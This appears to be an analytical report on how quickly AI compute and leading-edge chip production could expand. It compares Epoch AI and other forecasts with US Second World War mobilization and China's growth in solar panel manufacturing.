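A cost curve like *GATE*'s allows any speed of expansion if the buyer pays enough. Epoch AI has itself questioned the model's result that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, and has noted that the model does not fully represent steps that must happen in sequence. It argues that growth in computing power is likely to slow soon because larger projects take longer.

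The argument has two parts. Investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they do not know whether it will earn its money back. They will expand in stages and look at the returns before each new one. Larger stages also need things that take longer to build:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
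| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for new computing hardware. OpenAI's stock of hardware was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, the date Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave for a trillion-dollar cluster in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Because of the longer waits, Epoch AI expects the stock to reach $1 trillion around 2035, which means growth of about 1.5 times a year.

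Epoch AI gets a five-year delay by letting the waits accumulate as the stock grows. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps, so an extra year for each step, counted once, would delay the trillion-dollar stock by less than two years. The one-year estimate is also uncertain, since later in the same article Epoch AI gives eight months per tenfold step and calls four months plausible.

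Epoch AI lists several ways to shorten the wait. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when projects of that size usually take about two years. A government could also pay for a large programme in advance without waiting for returns. Epoch AI still doubts that such measures would prevent a slowdown.

VerWey's data give another reason to doubt that the wait keeps growing with scale. More than 50 of the fabs in his sample could start at least 100,000 wafers a month. These large fabs took an average of 655 to 731 days to build, depending on the region, about the same as fabs of all sizes. The wait gets longer when buyers move from existing factories to new ones, but a company that needs ten fabs can build several at once, at least until the toolmakers also have to expand.

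### Whether higher prices would bring more supply

Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, the author of the *AI 2027* compute forecast, think that suppliers would respond strongly to higher prices. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, they note that TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and estimate that Nvidia uses about 20% of TSMC's capacity. If the investment depreciates over five years, Nvidia's share is about $6 billion a year, while its revenue from the chips is around $200 billion. By their estimate, one year of Nvidia's earnings would pay for three years of TSMC's entire investment.

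*GATE*'s steep costs look more affordable in that light. If building fabs twice as fast multiplied the yearly fab cost of Nvidia's chips by 5.3, as in the worked example, that cost would rise from $6 billion to about $32 billion, or 16% of Nvidia's revenue excluding sales of the additional chips. Buyers could probably pay that if they expected demand to last. The comparison leaves out wages, materials and other running costs, and TSMC would still have to agree to build the fabs.

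Patel and Dean make a similar calculation for gas turbines, which can power data centres that cannot get a grid connection. The three largest makers expect to sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, enough for roughly 100 gigawatts, and together they invest about $5 billion a year. They are reluctant to expand because in the early 2000s they built factories for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed. If AI companies paid twice as much for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the makers' investment at the current rate. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so the buyers could afford the higher price.

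Patel and Dean think the same is probably true of most data-centre components. Their case is strongest for products such as turbines and copper wire, which several companies make and could produce more of by building factories of a familiar kind. It is weaker for EUV machines, which only one company makes.

They also think labour could run short, and that this shortage would take longer to fix with money. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employs more than 5,000 people, so 100 gigawatts at the same rate would need about 417,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and Patel and Dean expect higher pay to draw enough of them to data centres over the next few years.

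Even if supply responds well to price, companies have to order early enough. A data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, so developers have to decide in 2028 what to open in 2030. Patel and Dean estimate that if developers planned for spending to grow 30% a year and then wanted 40%, they would be about 20 gigawatts short in 2030. A new fab takes longer to build than a data centre, so chipmakers have to predict demand even further ahead.

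## The view that mobilization or automated factories could beat past rates

The forecasts so far assume that companies build chips for customers who expect a profit, and that people build and run the factories. Some writers drop the first assumption and ask what a government could do if it treated AI like a wartime project. Others drop the second and ask how fast factories could multiply if machines did all the work, including building more factories. Governments have mobilized industry before, but nobody has run an economy on machines alone, so the second argument depends entirely on calculation.

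### What a government project could add

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build very capable AI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out for Epoch AI how much computing power such a project could gather by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project at its peak (0.4%, or about $122 billion a year today) or the Apollo programme (0.8%, or about $244 billion). With the larger budget, the biggest training run would be

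0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first estimate assumes that hardware takes 80% of the money and that the computing power each dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year for three years. An H100 does 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. The estimate also assumes a 100-day run (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), chips running at 40% of their top speed, and a final factor of two from computing with less precise numbers. A second estimate, which extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI had earlier projected for 2030.

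They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim much of it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. The estimate is based on 40% utilization. If the chips drew their full rated power, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, roughly twice the new gas capacity.

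Berg and Ho expect chip clusters to be easier to speed up than power plants. They cite how fast xAI built Colossus, but that only shows how quickly a company can install existing chips. The estimate doesn't require a new fab, and 27 million H100-equivalents is little more than a quarter of what Dean expected the world to have by the same date. Much of the gain comes from pooling, which Berg and Ho think would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

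Private spending has since passed the Apollo benchmark. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $430 billion. Because private buyers already spend on that scale, a government that wanted more fabs would have to offer something besides money. It could promise to buy chips for ten years, which would remove the risk that makes TSMC cautious. It could also order toolmakers to serve chipmakers first. But the Defense Production Act is an American law, and most leading-edge wafers come from Taiwan. Berg and Ho concede that a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for such a project, could leave Nvidia unable to supply it.

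### How much sudden demand has sped up other factories

Epoch AI has also studied how production of other goods responded to emergencies. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined how quickly manufacturers could make robots if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They compared yearly growth before and after six shocks, including American and Soviet war production in the 1940s and the demand for artillery shells after Russia invaded Ukraine. American and European shell production, for example, was roughly flat before the invasion and then grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

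In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out small attack drones, at about 1.2, and American synthetic rubber, which sped up more than fourfold from almost nothing. They then apply the range to robots. Production of four-legged robots grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months. A shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold a year, doubling production every five to eight months.

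Leading-edge chip capacity grows about 14% a year, so by the same multiplication a shock of that size would bring growth of 60% to 150%. This estimate depends on the wartime comparison, and many of the wartime gains came from converting car factories. The only comparable stock of factories that could switch to making 3-nanometre chips is the fabs that already make other chips.

Denain and Rivière also checked their result against the supply of parts. A human-shaped robot needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, called reducers, which let small motors move heavy limbs. If every suitable reducer made today went into these robots, the world could build about 500,000 robots a year, some 30 times as many as in 2025. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If the shock came at the end of 2027, past shocks would imply 10 to 30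 million human-shaped robots a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for reducers and factories, Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

The check on parts lowered the forecast even though the forecasters are optimistic about reducers. They think a shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, partly because reducers need only micrometre accuracy and no clean rooms. They contrast this with semiconductors. A similar check for leading-edge chips would have to include EUV machines, which are far harder to make than reducers.

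### Factories that build factories

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and leave out robots that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from that possibility. In every past expansion, companies had to hire and train people to build and staff the new factories. If robots could do all this work, each new factory would add to the workforce that builds the next ones, and the supply of people would no longer limit growth.

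The note predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce, for a combined gain of about tenfold. Little of this would carry over to leading-edge fabs if they are already as automated as the Samsung engineer claims in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*.

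For the robot stage, Forethought uses two rough methods to estimate how quickly machines could copy themselves with today's physical technology. The first compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. For American manufacturers in 2022, the added value was about half the value of the buildings and machines. If all of it had gone into new buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under much better management might double theirs in a year or less.

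The second method estimates how soon a human-shaped robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But at that speed companies would have to build new factories in weeks and recover the cost in months, rather than over years as they do today. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing human office work with cheap AI lowers it to about one.

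Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough. They first estimate a doubling time of about a year, but end with "a few years". Their case for faster growth also relies partly on past rates, since they cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years, to support their estimate.

The first method also treats all manufacturing output as if it could be machinery, though much of it is food, clothing or medicine. It leaves out the mines and power stations that new factories would need.

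### The fastest rate at which an economy could copy itself

A better calculation has to follow each machine back through its suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, does this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) with input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. He used American tables that divide the economy into 398 industries and added data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out.

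He then looked for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if the economy put all its output back into production. In that mix every industry grows at the same rate, g, and

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials and services used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn equipment, and B the equipment required per dollar of yearly output. Economists call the highest possible g the Von Neumann growth rate. Suppose an economy's only industry used up 45 cents of its own product for each dollar of output, lost 5 cents to wear and needed 80 cents of equipment. It would have 50 cents left to invest and would grow at 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.625 a year.

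With free labour and factories run as they are now, Binder finds a rate of 0.61 and a doubling time of 1.1 years. The rates compound continuously, so 0.61 means growth of about 84% over a year. The table assumes that plants run around the clock except for normal maintenance, and each row adds a cost to the row above it.

| Assumption | Rate g | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
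| Labour is free | 0.85 | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and AI chips replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 101% | 1.0 years |
| Buildings take 6 months to become useful, equipment 1 month | 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 years |

The economy could still grow quickly with longer construction times. If every building took two years to become useful and all other equipment took six months, the growth rate would be 0.46 before consumption, and the economy would double in about 18 months. Costlier energy can slow growth by a similar amount. At the prices expected for 2030, a grid that ran entirely on solar panels and batteries would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.45.

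The calculation assumes complete automation and holds all other technology fixed. The doubling time falls to four to eight months if the automated economy also stops paying for things only human workers need, such as offices, and returns to older production methods that used more labour and less machinery.

### Why today's economy would start slowly

The United States could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines and metals. Construction accounts for 19.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with 4.7% in the US mix, and machinery accounts for 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Binder finds that shifting to the fastest-growing mix would take several years.

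He models it industry by industry, with consumption never falling below its present level. Machinery and metals start small and double within months. Energy is the slowest of the essential industries, since it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. If new plants worked as soon as companies paid for them and all spare output went into growth, energy output would double in 2.4 years. With realistic construction times and savings, doubling would take four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long, because by then the mix of industries has mostly changed. Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them.

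So if full automation arrived in 2030, energy output would first double in about 2034 or 2035. Chip output could grow faster, as machinery does in the model, if nothing specific to fabs held it back.

### Whether leading-edge chips would be the bottleneck

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling leading-edge chip production every year with current technology might be the hardest part of doubling everything, though probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. Binder (djbinder) replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment needed, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that if fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier.

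His figures support him on cost. Data centres account for about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix. If a fab ties up money for two years on average, the same money invested elsewhere at a growth rate of 0.59 would have grown 3.3-fold, so fab capacity is effectively about 3.3 times as expensive. An economy could easily afford that for such a small industry.

Binder's central case also requires a modest number of chips. It assumes that one server with eight H100 chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers, so about 10 million H100s could replace the entire American workforce of about 160 million. By Dean's estimate, the world already had that much AI computing power in March 2025. The server figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If the brain's computing power is 100 times higher than estimated,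 replacing the same workforce would take a billion chips, and the chip industry would no longer be a small part of the economy. Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power, but he expects that requirement to fall quickly.

The reader disagreed, arguing that the outcome depends on whether huge spending can make up for the long lead times of a very complex industry. Chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling. The reader's argument is the stronger one, because an input's share of total cost is a poor guide to whether the economy can do without it. EUV machines are a tiny part of world output, but without them chipmakers could not make the newest chips in volume at any price. Starting fabs earlier also requires someone to have foreseen the demand.

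Binder said that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. He probably did, because the tables group leading-edge processors with the simplest chips and have no separate line for EUV machines. He also treats the United States as a closed economy, although it buys most of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan and its EUV machines from the Netherlands.

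Another commenter suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to expand. An automated economy could then use older chips instead, but it would need more wafers and more electricity for the same computing power.

The models also treat new fabs as equivalent to existing ones, although a chipmaker has to raise the yield in each new fab. A refined version of the calculation includes a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips and extra time to bring new fabs into operation, but it assumes that AI would cut both to about a third of their length, so that a wafer would pass through the fab in about a month. The Samsung engineer expects no such speed-up.

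## Wartime production in the United States, 1940 to 1945

Berg and Ho took one budget for their AI project from the Manhattan Project, but that programme made only a few bombs, so the rest of the American war economy is a better test of how fast a government can expand factories. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 military aircraft. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. American factories delivered almost twice Roosevelt's goal in 1944 alone.

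### How fast output grew

The War Production Board, which oversaw war production from January 1942, valued all munitions at constant 1943 costs. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reproduces its totals. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) gives Federal Reserve indexes for single industries, with 1939 output set at 100. The figures in brackets compare each year with the one before.

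| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All munitions, US$ billion | 2.8 | 8.5 (3.0×) | 31.6 (3.7×) | 56.4 (1.8×) | 61.3 (1.1×) |
| Aircraft, index | 245 | 630 (2.6×) | 1,706 (2.7×) | 1,842 (1.1×) | 2,805 (1.5×) |
| Shipbuilding, index | 159 | 375 (2.4×) | 1,091 (2.9×) | 1,815 (1.7×) | 1,710 (0.9×) |
| Explosives and ammunition, index | 140 | 424 (3.0×) | 2,167 (5.1×) | 3,803 (1.8×) | 2,033 (0.5×) |

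Munitions output grew about 2.7-fold a year from 1940 to 1943 and then almost stopped growing. The shipbuilding index includes warships, but merchant shipbuilding followed nearly the same path and peaked in late 1943.

The aircraft figure for 1943 is probably a misprint for 2,842. As printed, it implies growth of only 8% in a year when total munitions output rose 78%. In December 1943 Stalin also credited the United States with making 8,000 to 10,000 aircraft a month, which is about the 1944 average or more. Counts of finished aircraft avoid the problem. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018) gives 6,086 for 1940, 19,433 for 1941 and 96,318 for 1944. Production therefore rose 16-fold in four years, almost exactly doubling each year on average. These counts understate the growth because the average aircraft also became heavier.

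These totals depend on how economists price goods that nobody had made in volume before. Kuznets thought that war plants in early 1943 were only about three-quarters as efficient as comparable civilian plants had been before the war, so the official costs exaggerated their output. His adjusted estimate of war output still rises 1.68-fold in 1943, only slightly less than the 1.78-fold rise in the Board's munitions total.

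Monthly figures show that munitions output had reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943 and grew more slowly in the second half of the year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the end of growth mainly to the military, which began to cut orders when it saw that it would soon have enough munitions. Steel, copper and aluminium output all peaked between June 1943 and March 1944, and the mills had spare capacity. But few spare workers were left, as unemployment had fallen from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster in months that followed high unemployment. The record therefore doesn't show how long factories could have kept growing if orders had continued.

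### How other countries compare

Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, compared the speed of mobilization across countries. Simple growth rates are misleading for this purpose, because a country that had armed before the war starts from a higher base. He therefore fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each country's war production up to its peak:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + b·t))

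Here y is output as a share of the wartime peak, k is the ceiling that output approaches, t is time in years, and a sets the date when output rises most steeply. Output rises faster the more negative b is, and a country takes 2 ln 9 / |b| years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

| Country | b | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.80 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | −1.56 | 2.8 |
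| Soviet Union | −1.32 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | −1.01 | 4.4 |

The United States expanded fastest, passing half its ceiling in about September 1942 on the fitted curve. But the four countries do not differ greatly, and the curve for the First World War uses only five yearly values. In each case the fast phase lasted two and a half to four and a half years.

Germany was an exception. Its war production rose too gradually for Harrison to fit a plausible curve, and it was still growing in mid-1944. German tank output nonetheless rose from 2,200 to 18,300 over four years, or 1.7-fold a year, under Allied bombing. The Soviet Union had a weaker industrial base and lost much of it to invasion, yet its war production came within 5% of its peak by the end of 1942, a year and a half before Germany's began to level off. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union got there sooner because it mass-produced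 a few designs. At the start of 1944, German factories were making 42 types of aircraft and Soviet factories 18.

### The depressed starting point

Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, argues that wartime production was not a "miracle". After ten years of depression, American industry had idle factories and workers to draw on. He notes that total industrial production rose 25% from 1941 to 1945, compared with 53% in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1925.

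The comparison depends heavily on the years he chose. By 1945 the government was already winding down war production, and 1921 was a slump year. From 1941 to 1944 industrial production rose 45%, against 38% from 1921 to 1924. Starting in 1941 also leaves out two years of rearmament.

Output in metalworking, the industry that made most weapons, shows how far recovery from the depression explains wartime growth. Ristuccia and Tooze, in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, set the industry's 1929 output at 100. It was 83 in 1939, 183 in 1941, 374 in 1943 and 382 in 1944. The rise from 83 to 100 was recovery, since the industry had made that much before. Growth beyond that needed more workers, machines and shifts. According to one estimate that Ilzetzki cites, the economy had no spare capacity left by 1941, yet metalworking output doubled in the next two years, growing 43%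 a year. Gropman puts the end of the slack later, since five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Either way, the depression can explain much of the growth before 1942 but not the doubling between 1941 and 1943.

If Gropman is right that industry as a whole grew only moderately, the enormous rise in weapons production must have come largely from making weapons instead of other goods.

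### Converted factories and new ones

War production rose from 2% of national output in 1939 to 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943. Much of the shift came from converting existing factories. The government stopped all production of passenger cars in February 1942. In 1939 the car industry had used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber, so the ban freed materials as well as workers and buildings. Chrysler made tanks and 59,000 anti-aircraft guns, and a maker of burial vaults switched to 100-pound bombs.

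Conversion worked best where the new product resembled the old one. The army could buy trucks straight from civilian lines, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that output of military vehicles, unlike that of most weapons, did not suddenly accelerate after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Converting to aircraft production was harder. Ford eventually refused further design changes at its Willow Run plant because they interrupted the line. Thousands of new aircraft flew from the factories to modification centres, where mechanics removed equipment and replaced it. The yearly production counts include these aircraft as finished.

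Most of the growth in aircraft production came from new factories. Aircraft factory floor space rose from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943, almost 13-fold, while the number of aircraft made per year rose about 16-fold from 1939 to 1944. Spending on factory construction of all kinds rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. About a third of the money went to aircraft plants and about a fifth to shipyards. Construction began to decline after the third quarter of 1942, about 15 months before munitions output peaked.

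Munitions output grew 6.6-fold from 1941 to 1943, while metalworking as a whole grew about twofold, so the share of metalworking devoted to weapons must have risen about 3.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this conversion to weapons accounts for a little over 60% of the growth in munitions, and the expansion of the industry accounts for the rest. The calculation is rough and ignores munitions such as explosives that come mostly from chemical plants. Growth in AI chip production has likewise come more from a rising share of wafers than from additional wafers.

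The difference is also visible across industries. This table covers the three years to 1943, the period most favourable to a record.

| Industry | Growth per year, 1940–1943 |
|---|---|
| All munitions | 172% |
| Shipbuilding | 125% |
| Aluminium | 65% |
| All metalworking | 48% |
| Industrial chemicals | 34% |
| Steel | 16% |

Steel was already a very large industry, and it grew at about the rate that SEMI projects for leading-edge chips. Part of that growth probably came from restarting idle mills.

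### Synthetic rubber, aluminium and machine tools

Synthetic rubber is the closest wartime parallel to a fab. The United States already had factories similar to those needed for most weapons, but almost none similar to those needed for synthetic rubber. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off most of the country's natural rubber supply. Tyre factories could shape rubber but not make it, so companies had to build chemical plants that turned petroleum or alcohol into a substitute. The government paid for 97% of the construction.

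Synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing, so its growth rate is enormous but of little use. The Federal Reserve index covers all rubber products, so it doesn't isolate synthetic rubber. The index rose 6% in 1942, when natural rubber was running out, and 33% in 1943. That timing fits new synthetic rubber plants starting up within a year or two, but the index combines products made from synthetic rubber with those made from stockpiled natural rubber.

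Rubber plants were also easier to copy than fabs. They used reactors, pumps and distillation columns that oil and chemical companies already knew how to build. No single supplier controlled a machine that every plant needed.

Aluminium provides a more reliable growth rate, because the industry was already large before the war and its smelters, like fabs, can't be converted from car factories. Critics had blamed Alcoa, the dominant producer, for expanding too slowly until 1941. Alcoa built new plants once government contracts removed most of the risk, and national output tripled from 1941 to 1943. Growth sped up each year, from 26% in 1940 to 76% in 1943, and then output fell 16% in 1944 as orders dropped.

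Wartime production depended on machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal parts to shape. Makers of engines, guns and tanks all needed them, as did the makers of machine tools themselves. The trade magazine *American Machinist* surveyed the country's installed tools only once every five years, so its figures cannot show how quickly the stock grew during the war. Ristuccia and Tooze used these figures to compare the United States with Germany, and found that investment in machinery contributed more to growth in Germany, while American factories raised output faster than they added equipment. American investigators concluded after the war that Germany had finished it with more machine tools per worker than the United States.

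Part of the explanation is that American factories used their equipment for more hours. Ilzetzki measures this for aircraft plants as the hours worked as a percentage of those a plant would work if its busiest shift ran around the clock. This was typically about 35% before and after the war. It peaked at 52% at the end of 1942 and fell in 1943 as new factories opened and productivity rose. A country short of machine tools could therefore get perhaps 50% more work from the ones it had.

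### Whether rationing of metals helped

The military ordered more than industry could make, so officials began ranking orders by urgency, with A-1 at the top, and suppliers had to fill the highest ranks first. But an official who gave his own project a low rank risked being blamed if it came late, so officials ranked nearly everything A-1. The government then created ranks above A-1, and too many orders were given those ranks as well.

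The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this system with rationing of steel, copper and aluminium. Seven agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, told the War Production Board how much metal their programmes needed. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors. The contractors passed allotment numbers to their subcontractors, and the numbers worked as ration tickets at the mills. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, while the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, of which 15.9 million reached the main contractors.

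Most historians have credited the plan with a large part of the American success. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and noted that munitions output almost doubled between 1942 and 1943. Losman and colleagues say that the plan resolved most materials problems by the end of 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to deserve the credit for the rise in weapons output. The War Production Board announced the plan in November 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July, when output was already at 86% of its peak. The yearly totals that Janeway used hide this timing. Statistical tests on the monthly figures show that growth sped up for most weapons in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before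 the trial began. A separate regression estimated that the plan had a positive effect on growth for nearly all types of weapon, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The agencies also left part of their allotments unused, which suggests that the metals were no longer very scarce.

The timing makes it very unlikely that the plan caused the surge of 1942. The timing is weaker evidence against rationing in general, because the ban on car production came earlier and the ranking system was in force throughout the surge. Landon-Lane and Rockoff prefer to compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, in which high profits drew in people and companies without a central plan. Their account of Alcoa supports this comparison, but private companies would hardly have stopped making cars in 1942 without the ban, since they could have sold every one.

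### Whether pressure made factories more productive

Wartime plants needed fewer and fewer hours to build each aircraft or ship. Economists have long treated this as proof that factories learn by producing. But Ilzetzki noticed that the government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so high productivity may have caused high output rather than the other way around.

He collected monthly records for 61 plants, which made 83 aircraft models on 204 production lines. To find changes in demand unrelated to a plant's own performance, he used the output of all other lines in the country that made the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters. The military chose between these types for strategic reasons. When it decided to escort bombers with more fighters, for example, every fighter plant got more orders whether or not it was efficient. He then compared productivity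 on lines whose demand rose with productivity on other lines in the same months.

Each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year, after allowing for longer use of buildings. Plants that were already using their buildings intensively at the start of the war had productivity gains 60% to 100% larger than other plants. They were more likely to adopt production-line methods, and they sent about 10% of their work to outside suppliers within six months of an increase in demand. Across the aircraft industry, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold. Productivity rose by about 35%, by one calculation from these figures.

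The finding about busy plants is less certain than the average effect. In the online appendix to a later version, Ilzetzki (2024) checks whether plant age could explain the busy-plant finding. The F-statistic for that check, which measures how well his method predicts demand, is only 3, and economists usually want at least 10.

Field doubts that the gains outlasted the war. He estimates that manufacturing output per unit of combined labour and capital grew 3.25% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 0.55% a year from 1941 to 1948. Workers had learned to make particular aircraft and ships, and nearly all that production ended in 1945. Ristuccia and Tooze object that Field, by choosing these years, leaves out the peak of the war as an anomaly. Some of the gains also came with lower quality. American yards built 2,710 Liberty cargo ships, and more than 100 sank within ten years of launch because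 their hulls or decks cracked at poor welds.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because Ilzetzki measures productivity during the surge and Field measures it three years after the war. Productivity during the surge matters more for forecasting how fast output can grow.

### What carries over to chips

The conversion of civilian industry resembles AI's growing use of leading-edge wafers. War production rose from 10% to 40% of national output in two years. Epoch AI's estimates put AI's share of advanced wafers at about 10% in 2025, and if that share rose as quickly, it would reach 40% by 2027. With total wafer output growing 15% a year, AI chipmakers would get about 2.3 times as many wafers each year as the year before. But the government could ban the production of civilian cars, while AI companies have to outbid phone and computer makers for each wafer.

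Chipmakers can also copy the wartime practice of building existing designs. Nearly every important American warplane had been designed before Pearl Harbor, so engineers did not have to design them while the factories were being built. TSMC is doing something similar when it adds fabs for its existing 3-nanometre process.

Fabs have much less slack than the wartime factories. They already run day and night, so they can't add a second or third shift as the aircraft plants did. TSMC's shipments in 2025 were about 87% of its capacity. Under pressure, chipmakers may still raise yields or move work to outside suppliers, but they have been refining mass production for decades, whereas the aircraft makers were replacing methods close to handwork.

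Chip capacity also takes longer to build. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft plants led to more floor space in use about nine months later, whereas a fab takes two to three years to build. Machine tools came from many manufacturers, and factories could use ordinary ones for a wide range of jobs, neither of which is true of EUV machines.

Munitions growth rates are therefore a fair comparison for AI chips while AI chips' share of wafers is still rising. Metalworking, which grew 48% a year, and aluminium, which grew 65%, are better comparisons for total leading-edge wafers. Both rates are far above the 14% that SEMI projects, though several companies could supply the equipment those industries used to expand. Metalworking's rate is below the 60% to 150% that chip capacity growth would reach if a shock sped it up as much as in Denain and Rivière's cases. Those cases included many products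 made by taking over existing factories.

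## China's expansion of solar panel and battery manufacturing

Chinese solar companies have expanded in peacetime about as fast as American aluminium makers did during the war. World capacity for solar wafers, almost all of it in China, grew about 58% a year from the end of 2020 to the end of 2023. Battery makers have grown at a similar pace, though batteries are harder to make.

Making a solar panel takes four stages. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon. Wafer factories melt the polysilicon into ingots and saw these into thin wafers, which cell factories turn into cells that generate electricity. Assembly lines then wire the cells together and seal them behind glass to make finished panels, called modules. Manufacturers measure capacity at every stage by the power that a year's worth of panels would produce in full sun, in gigawatts (GW).

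### Solar capacity by stage

The 2021 figures below come from the IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022). The 2024 figures come from *Trends 2025* (2025) by IEA PVPS, a solar research programme linked to the IEA. The 2025 figures come from the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (ITRPV, 2026), a yearly industry survey.

| World capacity at year end, GW | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2021–2024 | Growth per year, 2021–2025 |
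|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 250 | 1,625 | 1,230 | 87% | 49% |
| Wafers | 360 | 1,395 | 1,230 | 57% | 36% |
| Cells | 410 | 1,427 | 1,260 | 52% | 32% |
| Modules | 460 | 1,405 | 1,460 | 45% | 33% |

Part of the apparent fall in 2025 comes from a change of source. ITRPV counted about 1,500 GW of module capacity in 2024, more than IEA PVPS did, and its own figures show a drop of only about 3% in 2025. On either count, growth had stopped by 2025. In 2024 China held 97% of wafer capacity, 91% of cell capacity and 83% of module capacity.

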